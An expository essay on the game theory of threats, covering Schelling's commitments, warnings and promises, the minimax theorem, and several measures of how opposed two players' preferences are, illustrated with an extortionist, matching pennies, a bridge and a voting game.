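# Zero-Sum and Nearly Opposed Preferences: When Threats Are Rational

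## What a threat is, and the game theory needed to study one

A threat is an attempt to change what somebody does by announcing a harmful response that the threatener would prefer not to carry out. Blackmailers, trade unions, parents and governments with nuclear weapons all make threats. Threats are studied mostly in game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as the study of how the choices of rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Threats are useless between two agents whose preferences are exactly opposed, but they may be quite useful between two who conflict over nearly everything if both want to avoid some particular outcome.

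Suppose an extortionist can do 100 units of damage to a shop, but would lose 10 units himself in effort and risk. He demands 40 from the shopkeeper and tells her that he will wreck the shop if she refuses. Wrecking it gains him nothing in itself, so once she has refused, he would do better to walk away, and she may well know this.

### The shop as a game

The extortionist and the shopkeeper are the *players*. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could come up. The shopkeeper chooses first and has two strategies, to pay or to refuse. The extortionist chooses after seeing her choice, so each of his strategies must specify what he does if she pays and what he does if she refuses, which gives him four. Each pair of strategies leads to an *outcome*, and a *payoff* is a number for how good that outcome is for one player. The table lists his payoff first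 and hers second.

| Extortionist's strategy | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Never wreck | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |
| Wreck only if she refuses | 40, −40 | −10, −100 |
| Wreck only if she pays | 30, −140 | 0, 0 |
| Wreck whatever she does | 30, −140 | −10, −100 |

The threat is his plan to wreck the shop only if she refuses to pay. They have exactly opposed preferences about the payment, since every unit he gains is a unit she loses. But both would rather the shop not be wrecked, whether or not she has paid. A game in which the players disagree about some pairs of outcomes and agree about others is a *mixed-motive game*. In a *zero-sum game*, the players never agree in this way, because on suitable scales their payoffs add up to the same constant in every outcome.

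What will the two of them do? The usual tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash: a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only his or her own. If he never wrecks and she refuses, neither has a reason to change, so that is an equilibrium. But suppose that he plans to wreck only if she refuses, and she pays. By refusing she would lose 100 instead of 40, and he already has his money, so that is an equilibrium too. (There is one more, in which he would wreck only if she paid and she refuses. It ends like the first, with no payment and no damage.)

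So Nash equilibrium does not settle whether the extortionist gets his 40. Myerson argued in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that the players could not all believe a forecast that is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one of them would then have a reason to depart from it. That argument does not pick among equilibria when a game has several. The equilibrium in which she pays is also weak because Nash's test requires only that choices be optimal along the path that play actually takes, a general limitation described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). Since she pays, he never has to wreck anything, and the test does not cover whether he would.

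Her own decision depends on how likely she thinks the wrecking is. If she puts the chance at 30 per cent, refusing costs her 30 on average, which is less than the 40 demanded, so she refuses. At 50 per cent it costs her 50, so she pays. At 40 per cent she is indifferent. Comparing averages this way is valid only if the payoffs are *utilities*, numbers chosen so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average, called its *expected utility*. Amounts of money often don't meet this condition. For example, a shopkeeper whom a loss of 100 would bankrupt might gladly pay 40 to avoid a 30 per cent chance of it, and her utilities would have to reflect that. In the shop example, we assume that each player's utility equals the money he or she gains or loses.

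A person's utilities come from her choices among gambles. If her worst outcome has utility 0 and her best has utility 1, the utility of an outcome in between is the probability p at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary. Multiplying all her utilities by seven and adding three gives numbers that describe the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. His utilities come from his choices in the same way, with their own arbitrary zero and unit, and no choice that either of them makes determines how the two scales compare. "She would lose ten times as much as he would" is therefore a fact about money in this example, but it has no meaning as a statement about utilities unless someone supplies a common unit, which the theory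 does not do.

### What a player can guarantee

A player's *security level* is the highest expected payoff they can guarantee whatever the other player does. If the shopkeeper pays, her worst payoff is −140, which she gets if the extortionist takes the money and wrecks the shop anyway. If she refuses, her worst payoff is −100, so her security level is −100. The extortionist can guarantee himself 0 by never wrecking anything.

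Sometimes a player can guarantee more by choosing at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of the player's plans, and a random device picks one accordingly. Mixing doesn't help in the shop, but it does in matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins Odd's penny if the two match, and otherwise Odd wins Even's. If Even is certain to play heads and Odd guesses this, Odd plays tails and wins. The same goes for tails, so neither fixed choice guarantees Even more than −1.

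If Even shows heads with probability *p*, Even's expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, when Odd shows heads, and 1 − 2*p* when Odd shows tails. One of these is negative unless *p* is one half, in which case both are zero. Even can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing the coin. The guarantee still holds if Odd knows about the toss, provided Odd can't see how the coin lands. Odd can likewise keep Even's expected payoff from exceeding 0 by tossing a coin too.

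The two figures are equal in the pennies game because of a general result, John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928. It states that in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, if both players may use mixed strategies, the most that one player can guarantee himself equals the least to which the other can hold him. Each can therefore play for that figure whatever the other intends or announces, which is the basic reason threats have no place in such games.

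Odd's safest play also holds Even down to 0. In the shop, harming the other player and helping oneself require different actions. The extortionist can hold the shopkeeper down to −100, but only by wrecking the shop, which leaves him 10 worse off than going home. A threat relies on a harm like this, which the person making the threat can inflict but would rather not. If the shopkeeper believes him, he can ask for any amount below 100.

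### How the question arose

The minimax theorem gave game theory a firm answer for games of pure conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, written during the nuclear arms race, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) complained that the field had little comparable advice for mixed-motive situations such as strikes, price wars, blackmail, criminal deterrence and the threat of war. He thought complete opposition was rare even in war, except in a war of extermination. A strike that ruins the employer does the union no good, and the most successful strike may be one that never happens. He argued that deterrence requires both conflict and common interest, so it makes no sense between parties who agree on everything or between parties who agree on nothing. He proposed to treat the zero-sum game as a limiting case and the mixed-motive game as the main subject.

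The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Schelling a share of the 2005 economics prize, gives a similar account, describing a turn away from games like chess. But according to Myerson, most game theory in the 1950s was about cooperation and used a "coalitional form" that records only how much each group of players could guarantee itself by acting together. That form also covered non-zero-sum games, but it left out who moves when, who knows what, and who can bind himself, which a theory of threats can hardly do without. Studying threats therefore required a way to represent these details as well as more non-zero-sum examples. Myerson traces the later work of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who made Nash's equilibrium the standard tool of the field, partly to the questions Schelling had raised about commitment.

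The idea that a single conflict can contain a shared interest used to be less familiar. In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, who had been a Marxist economist in the 1930s and later Britain's defence minister. Strachey was full of praise for the book, and Schelling wondered which of its subtler arguments had impressed him. Strachey had been impressed by a more basic point, that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure. He had known that enemies could have interests in common, but had thought of those interests as separate from the conflict.

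### Commitments, threats, warnings and promises

Schelling builds his definitions on the *commitment*, a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that one will follow a stated course of action. In his example, a man wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and must take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling adds that the seller could escape this choice by finding the third party and paying him to call off the bet. A simpler example is a person who dreads a dinner invitation and arranges a prior engagement. Both are *unconditional commitments*, which fix an action and have the same effect as moving first.

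In a *threat*, a player declares that if the other player acts in a certain way, he will respond with something he would rather not do once she has acted. A parent driving to the beach tells two quarrelling children that one more word means turning the car round, though the parent wants to go to the beach too. An unconditional commitment would be useless, because the children have no reason to be quiet if their behaviour doesn't affect where they are going. The same is true in the table for the shop. If the extortionist commits himself never to wreck the shop, the shopkeeper refuses to pay. If he commits himself to wreck it whatever she does, she still refuses, because paying would only add 40 to her losses. He needs the conditional plan, and she must hear of it before she chooses.

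The threatener must also be committed to carrying out the threat, or at least appear to be. Schelling observes that someone who threatens to blow up himself and his companion over an open window will not get the window closed unless he has somehow left himself no choice but to follow through.

In ordinary speech people also "threaten" to do what they would want to do anyway, which Schelling prefers to call a *warning*. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since calling them is in her interest if he stays. If she says that she will shoot him, that is a threat. A true warning can leave both sides better off if it is believed, because it helps them avoid an outcome that neither wants, but the speaker may have trouble proving that it is true. A threat can also be turned into a warning. Suppose that the extortionist arranges matters so that he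 would lose by backing down, and only then speaks to the shopkeeper. What he tells her is in effect a warning, because he has already changed his own incentives.

Schelling found the *promise* harder to define. A natural definition is a commitment that the other party welcomes. A borrower who signs a loan contract, for example, allows the lender to sue her, and she gains too because she might get no loan otherwise. But some promises exist only to make a threat work. A government's threat to hunt spies without mercy makes them come forward only if it also promises immunity to those who do, and the spies as a group might have preferred neither the threat nor the promise. Schelling then suggested that a promise may be better defined as a commitment that the other party controls and can enforce or waive, but he found cases that blur this definition too. In the end he treated threat and promise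 as names for different aspects of one tactic, binding oneself selectively and conditionally. An extortionist's demand has both aspects, because his threat to wreck a shop is useful only if the shopkeeper also believes that he won't wreck it if he is paid.

None of these definitions requires a threat to hurt the target more than the threatener. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken roughly that view in *Games and Decisions* (1957), and Schelling thought they were mistaken. A target who believes that the threatener is bound to respond as he says has only her own payoffs to compare, and if she doesn't believe it, she can ignore the threat. The driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, even though he would lose more in the crash. If wrecking the shop cost the extortionist 300 instead of 10, a shopkeeper who was certain that he would do it would still rather lose 40 than 100. The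 theory therefore doesn't need to compare the two players' pain, for which it has no common unit.

The threatener's own cost does matter, however, if the target might refuse by mistake or out of stubbornness. Schelling conceded this point. An extortionist who is bound to carry out his threat, at a cost of 10, comes out ahead on average if the chance of refusal is below 80 per cent. At a cost of 300, the chance must be below about 12 per cent. Even this calculation compares his possible loss only with his own possible gain, not with the target's payoffs.

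## How to say how opposed two players are

A threat relies on something that both players want to avoid, so a theory of threats needs a way to describe how far two people's preferences conflict. Schelling used a diagram in which each outcome of a game is a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The points lie on a falling line in a game of pure conflict, because whatever helps one player hurts the other, and on a rising line in a game of pure common interest. In a mixed-motive game, the line between at least one pair of points falls and the line between at least one other pair rises. In the example of the extortionist and the shop, the line from "no payment, no damage" (0, 0) to "payment, no damage" (40, −40) falls, but the line from "no payment, damage" (−10, −100) to (0, 0) rises.

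Schelling's example was Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. They are in pure conflict if Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one. They have a pure common interest if both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is. In the mixed version, both are again rewarded for meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another. The three versions differ only in how the two men's preferences relate. In each, a man's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do, and he knows that the other is guessing about him too.

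### Why opposite rankings are not enough

Two players can rank all outcomes in opposite order and still have something to agree about. Here is a variant of matching pennies in which Even can lower the stakes by showing tails. The payoffs are utilities, with Even's listed first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Even shows tails | 4, 7 | 7, 4 |

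Even's order of preference over the four outcomes is the reverse of Odd's. But if Odd tosses the coin, each player's expected payoff is 5 when Even shows heads and 5.5 when Even shows tails, so both want Even to show tails.

On Schelling's diagram, these four points lie on a falling curve that bulges outwards. A gamble between two outcomes lies on the straight line that joins them. An even gamble between the two extreme outcomes is at (5, 5), which is worse for both players than an even gamble between the two middle ones, at (5.5, 5.5). Wherever the curve bends, the players can agree on a change like this that benefits them both. Schelling noted that once players can use random devices, pure conflict requires the points, plotted in utilities, to lie on a straight line. The same is true of pure common interest, because people who rank outcomes identically may still disagree about whether a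 middling outcome is better than a gamble between a good one and a bad one.

The diagram must also include everything the players could do to each other. If one of them can offer compensation for yielding, or threaten damage from outside the original game, that adds points off the line. Even two games of pure conflict can create a common interest when people play them together, unless their lines have the same slope. Suppose the first game is worth 3 to Even and 1 to Odd, the second is worth 1 to Even and 3 to Odd, and each player gains a game's value to him if he wins it and loses the same amount if he doesn't. Both finish 2 ahead if each wins the game he cares about more, and 2 behind if each wins the other one.

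### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if any change of mixed strategies, by one or both players, that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's. Every zero-sum game meets this condition. Some writers treated strictly competitive games as a wider class, but the game theorist Robert Aumann asserted in a 1987 survey that they were only zero-sum games on other utility scales. He gave no proof, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. They showed that in any such game there are a positive number λ and a constant k such that Odd's payoff equals k − λ × (Even's payoff) in every outcome. Changing the unit and zero of one player's utilities then makes the game zero-sum.

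One of their proofs runs roughly as follows. Even's best outcome must be Odd's worst, and Odd's best must be Even's worst, because otherwise there would be a change they did not disagree about. So we can scale Even's gains and Odd's losses so that both run from 0 to 1. Suppose that gain and loss still differ in some cells of the table, and take the cell where they differ most. The players can mix their strategies, moving gradually from Even's worst cell towards Even's best, until Even's expected gain equals the gain in the chosen cell. Because the game is strictly competitive, Odd's expected loss must then equal the loss in that cell too. So the average difference across the mixture must equal the largest difference in the table. But the mixture gives some weight to Even's best cell, where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller. This contradiction shows that gain equals loss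 in every cell.

The pennies variant fails at the step about Odd's loss. If Even always shows heads and Odd shows heads 70 per cent of the time, Even's expected payoff is 7 and Odd's is 3. If both show tails, Even still gets 7 but Odd gets 4, so Even is indifferent between the two and Odd prefers that both show tails.

Players who randomise independently can produce only some of the possible lotteries over the cells, which makes the result much harder to prove. If they could compare every lottery, exactly opposite choices would imply mirror-image utilities, because those choices fix each player's utilities except for the zero and the unit. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, gave a short proof using a 1978 theorem of Fishburn and Roberts, which establishes the same uniqueness for independent mixing. Their version also covers games with infinitely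 many strategies. They warn that opposition over sure outcomes does not in general carry over to mixed strategies. Howard Raiffa had defined strict competition by sure outcomes alone in 1953, and Adler and colleagues dismissed the resulting wider class of games as being of no interest. That class is relevant to threats because it includes games like the pennies variant, in which the players have a little in common.

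Having the same equilibria as a zero-sum game is a much weaker property. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) defines a class of games that become zero-sum when each player's payoffs are adjusted by amounts that depend only on what the other player does. These adjustments don't change which of a player's own strategies is best, so the equilibria stay the same. Suppose two neighbours can each do the other a favour, which costs 1 to do and is worth 3 to receive. Subtract 2 from each neighbour's payoff whenever the other does the favour, and the game is zero-sum. In both versions the only equilibrium is that neither does the favour. But in the original version both would rather exchange favours than do nothing, and a threat to withhold a favour would depend on the payoffs that the subtraction removes.

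### Two kinds of near-opposition

People might call a game "nearly zero-sum" for two different reasons. In a *nearly constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs, suitably scaled, add up to almost the same number in every outcome. The pennies variant is an example, since its payoffs always add up to 10 or 11. In a *shared-disaster game*, the players are opposed over most outcomes but both strongly want to avoid a few. Suppose two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge, and if both wait, they toss a coin to decide who crosses first.

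| | Second driver waits | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| First driver goes | 10, 0 | −90, −90 |

The drivers' payoffs add up to 10 in every outcome except the collision, where they add up to −180. If a collision were impossible, the drivers' preferences would be completely opposed.

Even and Odd share an interest in at most a single unit, while the drivers share an interest in avoiding a loss many times greater than anything they are competing for. Strikes and nuclear confrontations look more like the drivers' game. A measure of opposition should presumably distinguish the two games, and there are several candidates.

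### Distance from a constant sum

The most direct measure is the largest departure from a constant sum that remains after choosing the best scales. Put the first player's payoffs u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiply the second player's payoffs u₂ by a positive number λ, and choose λ and a constant k to make the worst error as small as possible:

ε = min over λ and k of the largest |u₁ + λu₂ − k| in any outcome.

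The theorem on strictly competitive games implies that ε is zero only for those games, leaving aside games in which a player is indifferent among all outcomes. ε can't exceed 0.5, because as λ shrinks towards zero only u₁ is left, and all its values lie within 0.5 of its midpoint. When two players have identical interests, ε equals 0.5.

For the pennies variant, with both players' payoffs divided by ten, the sums are 1 and 1.1. Setting k at 1.05 gives an ε of 0.05, and no other λ gives a smaller one. For the bridge, ε is 0.5. Giving the second driver's payoffs any weight moves the collision's sum further from the sums for the other outcomes, so the error is smallest as that weight approaches zero. By this measure, the drivers are as far from pure conflict as two people who want exactly the same thing.

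### A common part and a competitive part

Another approach splits the game in two. Let A be the table of the first player's payoffs and B the table of the second player's. Then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first term is a game in which both players always receive the same payoff, and the second is a zero-sum game. This split is unique because the common part has to be the average of the two payoffs. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If the first takes the beach and the second takes the airport, they earn $600 and $80. The common part gives each vendor $340, and the zero-sum part adds $260 for the first and subtracts $260 for the second. Kalai and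 Kalai use the split to define a bargaining value, which is part of the theory of bargaining under threats.

In the pennies variant, the common part is 5 or 5.5, while the first player's competitive part ranges from −5 to 5. On the bridge, the competitive part has the same range, but the common part ranges from −90 to 5. Unlike ε, the split shows both how much the drivers are competing over and how much they could lose together.

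It does, however, require a common unit for the two players' utilities. If we measure Odd's utilities in ordinary matching pennies in units a third as large, Odd wins or loses 3 instead of 1. The players' preferences are unchanged and the game is still one of pure conflict, but when Even wins, the common part is now −1 instead of 0, and Even's competitive part is 2 instead of 1. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by assuming that the players can pay each other and that each values money at its face amount. In the longer version of their work, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they accept that this rules out many important applications.

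### Correlation

Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, suggested measuring how harmonious two players' interests are by the correlation between their payoffs across all the cells of the table. The usual Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(u₁ − m₁)(u₂ − m₂) / √[Σ(u₁ − m₁)² · Σ(u₂ − m₂)²],

where m₁ and m₂ are the players' average payoffs. It is −1 in a zero-sum game and 1 when interests coincide. Changing either player's unit or zero makes no difference. Zizzo counts every outcome, and not just the equilibria, because an equilibrium can hide a conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, both end up with the same payoff.

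The correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.99 in the pennies variant and 0.99 in the bridge example. In the bridge example, the collision is so far from the other outcomes that it almost completely determines the correlation. Spearman's correlation removes this effect by replacing payoffs with their ranks. It is 0.2 for the bridge example and −1 for the pennies variant, where it does not reflect the players' small common interest.

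Both correlations depend on how many times each outcome appears in the table. Suppose we list "wait" twice for each driver, once with the radio on and once with it off. The drivers' situation is the same, but the table now has nine cells, only one of which is a collision, and the rank correlation falls from 0.2 to −0.33. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), which uses rank correlation in a model of debate, first removes dominated strategies, meaning those that do worse than some alternative. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because an exact copy of a strategy does no worse than the original and so stays in the table.

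Correlation works better when the payoffs come from a known distribution. In *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, the payoffs are drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Once their average and spread are fixed, only the correlation between the two players' payoffs can vary. As it rises from −1 to 1, the game changes smoothly from zero-sum to identical interests. A bell-shaped distribution does not fit payoffs that include a rare disaster like the collision.

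### The share of joint demands that the players cannot meet

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, proposed an index of conflict of interest in 1970. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, describes how it works. Start from the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs that the players receive if they fail to agree. Draw a rectangle from there to the imaginary point at which each would get his own best payoff. The index c is the fraction of that rectangle's area that the players cannot reach together:

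c = unreachable area / total area.

If both players can get their best payoff at once, c is 0. Changing one player's unit multiplies both areas by the same factor, so the index does not require a common unit.

This measure requires a disagreement point, and Hausken thinks the most plausible choice is the pair of security levels. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem then implies that c is 1, because the security levels lie on the line of possible outcomes and no outcome is better for both players. In the pennies variant, each player can guarantee about 5.38 by randomising. A gamble between the two middle outcomes can give both 5.5, but they can't both do much better than that, so c is about 0.999.

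On the bridge, each driver can guarantee 0 by waiting. The rectangle is then a square with sides of 10. Gambles over who crosses first cover half of it, leaving an area of 50 unreachable, so c is 0.5. If we instead assume that the drivers collide when they fail to agree, the square has sides of 100, the unreachable area is still 50, and c is 0.005. A worse collision would make c even smaller.

Hausken objects to this last property. Axelrod reasoned that players have more reason to give in when they could lose more by holding out. Hausken replies that each player will also expect the *other* to give in, and will insist more stubbornly. He also objects that the index depends on tempting payoffs that neither player could realistically obtain. In his example, giving each player one more strategy, with a high payoff that occurs in no equilibrium, raises c from 1/6 to 2/3.

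In *Risk limits, conflict, and equilibrium selection in games with multiple equilibria*, Hausken (2009) later interpreted the index more usefully as the product of the two players' risk limits. A player's risk limit is the highest chance of disaster at which he would still hold out for his preferred outcome. A driver who goes gets 10 if the other waits and −90 if they collide, while giving way gets him 0, so he should accept up to a 10 per cent chance of a collision. The product for the two drivers is 0.01, twice the earlier figure, because this version counts only the two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits, and not the gambles between them.

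Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, tested Axelrod's index in an experiment. The index was a good predictor of how long people took to agree, but not of how often they failed to agree. So a low value of c does not guarantee that the players will reach an agreement.

### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | Value in a zero-sum game | Pennies variant | Bridge | Needs a common unit? |
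|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a constant sum, ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
| Range of common part; range of competitive part | 0; any positive number | 0.5; 10 | 95; 10 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | −0.99 | 0.99 | No |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | No |
| Axelrod's index, from security levels | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | No |
| Axelrod's index, from the collision | – | – | 0.005 | No |

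By all of these measures, the pennies variant is close to pure conflict. They give different results for the bridge because the collision affects each one differently. It dominates ε and the Pearson correlation, but in the rank correlation it is only the worst outcome, however bad it is. If we calculate Axelrod's index from the security levels, the collision has no effect, because it is worse than what either driver can guarantee.

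A single number is therefore a poor summary of a shared-disaster game for studying threats. It is more informative to separate how much the players are competing for from how much they could lose together, as the common and competitive parts do. Without a common unit, we can still compare each player's possible loss with their own possible gain, as the risk limits do. The spite weight is a different kind of measure. It describes how much a player values the other's loss, and it also needs a common unit.

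All these measures also omit who can bring about which outcome, which a threatener needs to know. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Open problem: how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, gave an example in which each player receives 1 or 0 depending only on his own choice. If we change the table so that each player's payoff depends only on the *other's* choice, it still contains the same four pairs of payoffs, so ε, the common and competitive parts, and the correlations stay the same. Axelrod's index shows no conflict in either table, because both players can have their best payoff at once. But neither player can harm the other in the original table, while in the altered one each can do so without lowering his own payoff.

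## Why threats are useless between two completely opposed players

Two arguments imply that completely opposed players cannot usefully threaten each other. The first depends only on how the players rank the possible outcomes. The second depends on what each player can guarantee, and it also covers promises, bluffs and other attempts at influence.

### The argument from rankings

A threat involves three outcomes. In *compliance*, the target does what the threatener demands. In *mercy*, she defies him and he does nothing. In *punishment*, she defies him and he carries out the threat. In the shop example, the payoffs (his first) are 40, −40 for compliance, 0, 0 for mercy and −10, −100 for punishment. A threat can work only if four things are true:

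1. She prefers mercy to compliance. Otherwise she would comply without a threat.
2. He prefers compliance to mercy. Otherwise he has nothing to gain.
3. She prefers compliance to punishment. Otherwise she would defy him even if she were certain that he would punish her.
4. He prefers mercy to punishment. Otherwise punishing her would be in his own interest, and his announcement would be a warning.

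The threatener prefers compliance to mercy and mercy to punishment, so he must prefer compliance to punishment. The target also prefers compliance to punishment. But completely opposed players never rank two outcomes the same way, so they can't both have this preference.

The argument still works without the fourth condition, so it doesn't rest only on the meaning of "threat". Suppose punishing her is in the extortionist's interest because he is now a rival shopkeeper who gains exactly what she loses. Wrecking her shop is then worth 100 to him. He would rather wreck it than take her 40, so he has no reason to offer her the choice. She also has no reason to pay, because he would take the money and wreck the shop anyway. Even an enforceable contract wouldn't help them. He would accept no less than 100 to leave the shop alone, and she would pay no more than 100 to save it, so the only possible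 price is 100, which leaves both indifferent to the deal.

The three outcomes may be gambles, so the players must be opposed over gambles too. In chess, Schelling's standard example of a zero-sum game, the two players rank a win, a draw and a loss in opposite orders. But suppose it is the last round of a tournament and both would be fairly content with a draw, which each gives a utility of 0.7, where a win is 1 and a loss is 0. Black is slightly ahead, and if they play on quietly she will win 20 per cent of the time and otherwise draw. White offers a draw and says that if she refuses, he will start a wild attack that either of them is equally likely to win.

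| | White's expected utility | Black's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the draw | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| She refuses and he plays quietly | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| She refuses and he attacks | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four conditions hold, so White has a genuine threat. A chess game is pure conflict only if the players' utilities for a draw add up to 1, as they do when both players care only about their expected score.

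Different beliefs can also make threats useful between opposed players. Suppose two opponents care only about winning, but each thinks he has a 30 per cent chance in a tie-break. Both would then prefer an even gamble to the tie-break, so one could threaten the other with the tie-break as a punishment. Game theorists usually exclude this case by assuming that players agree on the probabilities of chance events, and the impossibility of threats depends on that assumption.

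### The argument from guarantees

The ranking argument shows that there are no threats, in the strict sense, between completely opposed players. It leaves open whether one of them could gain from some other kind of announcement. Schelling had a broader argument. He wrote that threats, promises and suggestions are "of no consequence" in the accepted theory of zero-sum games, because any such influence, unless it is harmless, must put one player at a disadvantage, and that player can escape it by using a minimax strategy. A *minimax strategy* here is one that guarantees a player's security level. The argument has three premises:

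1. In a zero-sum game, anything that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's by the same amount.
2. By the minimax theorem, the two players' security levels add up to the whole of the constant sum. If one player gets more than his security level, the other must be getting less than hers.
3. A player who would get less than her security level can play her minimax strategy instead, whatever the other player has announced.

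So if both players are rational, no announcement can change either player's expected payoff. In matching pennies, Even can promise to show heads, swear never to show heads, or threaten to show tails if Odd does. Odd doesn't need to know whether Even is sincere, because tossing a coin gives Odd an expected payoff of 0 whatever Even does. Even's words might affect which of several equally safe strategies Odd chooses, but that would be harmless in Schelling's sense.

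Committing to a strategy in advance doesn't help either. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed zero-sum games by imagining that one player chooses a mixed strategy first and the other replies, knowing the probabilities but not the outcome. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, use the term *commitment value* for the payoff that the first player can secure in this way against a rational opponent. In a zero-sum game, it equals the security level. If Even is bound to show heads 70 per cent of the time, Odd will always show tails, and Even will lose 0.4 on average. Even's best commitment is to toss the coin, which gives 0 on average, and Even could get that without committing.

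The extortionist, by contrast, can raise his payoff from 0 to 40 by committing to his threat. His conditional plan is one of the strategies in the table for the shop. The result about commitment in zero-sum games therefore covers conditional threats as well as unconditional commitments, provided the strategies include conditional plans.

### Apparent exceptions

A chess player who "threatens" to take the opponent's queen is giving a warning, in Schelling's terms, because the player would want to take it anyway. An opponent who can read the board doesn't need the warning. A real threat would commit the player to a move they would rather not make, such as "If you take my bishop, I'll give away my queen." The opponent would still take the bishop, because being given the queen as well would only help them.

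Threats are useless even in a fight to the death, if the fighters care only about surviving and exactly one of them will. One fighter may accept a cut on the arm to give the other a deeper one, but health matters to them only as a means to survival. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and exchanging wounds would raise the first fighter's chance to 60 per cent and lower the second's to 40 per cent. The first would do it without demanding anything beforehand. If the exchange would lower the first fighter's chance instead, the second would welcome it. The first fighter can't use it as a threat in either case. Threats can work if both might die of their wounds, or if the survivor would mind losing an arm, because there are then outcomes that both want to avoid.

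Now suppose that Even sees Odd's penny before choosing. Even can announce, "Whatever you show, I'll show the same", and will win a penny every time. This conditional plan harms Odd, but it is also what Even wants to do, and it works just as well if Even says nothing, because the gain comes from seeing the penny. If Even can see Odd's penny only a quarter of the time, Even wins 0.25 on average, since they both do best to toss a coin when Even can't see. Peeking raises Even's security level, but the game is still zero-sum, and Even can't use threats to get more than that level.

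Bluster can work against a player who is easily rattled into making mistakes. Suppose Even's bluster makes Odd show heads 60 per cent of the time. Even can then win 0.2 on average by always showing heads. Odd could have prevented this by tossing a coin, which would also ensure that Even's mistakes couldn't hurt Odd. De Wolf (1999), in *Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games*, calls such strategies optimal because they guarantee a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponents do.

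The assumption that players don't make mistakes is quite demanding in chess. A minimax strategy exists, but nobody knows what it is, so a nervous player may well retreat from an attack that would have failed. Threatening behaviour can therefore work between real opponents, but the theory implies that when it does, someone has made a mistake. In the shop, by contrast, a perfectly rational shopkeeper will pay the extortionist if he believes the threat.

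A chess player could threaten to publish his opponent's private letters unless she loses on purpose. The threat might work even if publishing them would ruin his own reputation. Schelling counts such outside damage as part of the game, so the two players are no longer in pure conflict. The example therefore doesn't contradict the claim that threats are useless in pure conflict, but the claim applies to fewer cases, because most real opponents can hurt each other outside their contest. Complete opposition is thus a more plausible description of a game with enforced rules than of the players' whole relationship.

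### Why the result does not extend to three players

When three players divide a fixed sum, a gain for one is still a loss for the other two taken together. But two of them can share an interest at the expense of the third. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl divide 100 by majority vote, and Anna and Ben are about to vote to split it equally between themselves. Anna then demands 60 and threatens that if Ben refuses, she will vote with Carl for a division that gives Carl 55 and her only 45.

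| | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gives in | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Ben refuses and Anna still votes with him | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ben refuses and Anna votes with Carl | 45 | 0 | 55 |

The payoffs always add up to 100, but all four conditions for a threat hold between Anna and Ben. If Anna carried out her threat, she would lose 5, Ben would lose 50, and Carl would gain 55. Anna may not succeed, because Ben can threaten her in the same way and Carl would encourage him to refuse.

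The minimax argument fails here because any two voters can leave the third with nothing. Each voter's security level is therefore 0, and the three security levels add up to 0 instead of 100. The full 100 is still contested, and a voter who falls back on what he can guarantee may get nothing.

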